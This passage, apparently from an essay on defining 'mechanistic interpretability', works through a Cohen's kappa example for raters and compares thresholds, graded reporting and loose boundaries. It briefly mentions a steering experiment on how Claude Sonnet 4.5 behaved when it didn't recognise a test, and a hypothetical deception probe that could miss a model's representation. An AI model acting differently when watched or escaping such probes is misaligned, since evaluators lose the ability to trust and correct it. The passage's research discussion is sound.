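| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on $40 + 30 = 70$ papers, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.70. Rater A says yes to 60% of the papers and rater B to 50%. If they gave those answers at random, they would both say yes to 30% of the papers and both say no to 20%, so the expected agreement $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they cover:

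$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.4.$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Many researchers would call 0.4 fair or moderate, though those labels are conventions too.

The pattern of disagreement can be more informative than kappa. Suppose A consistently applies the broad technical definition and B consistently applies the narrow one. Everything that meets the narrow definition also meets the broad one, so B should never accept a paper that A rejects. With the same totals as in the invented table, both would accept 50 papers, A alone would accept 10, and both would reject 40. Agreement would be 90% and kappa 0.8. In the invented table, however, B alone accepts 10 papers. A difference in strictness can't explain those 10, so at least one rater must be using another criterion or applying a definition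 inconsistently.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every paper gets the same answer. For example, two raters might judge 100 submissions to a mechanistic interpretability workshop. Both accept 90 of them, and each accepts five that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the papers, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. A useful study would therefore need a mixture of clear and difficult cases from both communities. It should also hide the authors' names from some of the raters. If the raters who saw the names gave different verdicts, that would be direct evidence for the cultural senses of the term.

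### Thresholds, degrees or no boundary

The most obvious way to resolve these disagreements is to set fixed thresholds. For example, a rewrite might count only if it covers a quarter of a model's parameters and the rewritten model performs as well as one trained with 90% of the original compute. The verdicts would be easy to reproduce, but the thresholds would be arbitrary, and a result of 89% would fail although it is practically the same as one of 91%. Researchers would also have a reason to choose parts that are large and easy to replace, whether or not anyone learns much from them. Fixed thresholds seem most useful within a single benchmark, where everyone uses the same model and measure.

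Reporting degrees of understanding avoids these sharp cutoffs. Researchers could state which part of the network they studied, what intervention they made, how much of the behaviour their explanation covers and how much performance a replacement keeps. Barez and colleagues similarly discuss what each method assumes about a model's internals, which mechanistic claims it supports and how strongly, to separate disagreements about evidence from disagreements about words. Reporting degrees seems the best remedy for published research, though it doesn't help a funder or conference reviewer who has to answer yes or no. The numbers can also look more precise than they are if they depend on a poorly chosen deletion method.

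The remaining option is to stop enforcing a boundary around "mechanistic" work, as recent workshops have nearly done. There is a good case for this, because an experiment's result doesn't depend on its label. Researchers can test whether a probe is reliable without settling what "mechanistic" means. A strict boundary might also have kept useful work from being noticed, such as the steering experiment that showed how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved when it didn't recognise a test. The 2025 workshop, which used a broad definition, drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno. Saphra and Wiegreffe, despite their complaints, credit the newer community with making interpretability popular.

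A loose boundary does more harm when researchers use the label instead of describing their evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shared name gives an impression of unity while the two communities continue to duplicate each other's work. Barez and colleagues worry that papers under the same name support very different conclusions, since showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than identifying the mechanism behind it. Suppose a company announces that a mechanistic analysis found no sign of deception in its model. If the analysis was a single linear probe, the model may represent deception in a way the probe missed. The company could prevent this misunderstanding, even without a settled definition, by saying that it trained a probe, which examples it used, and whether it tested the result by intervening on the model.
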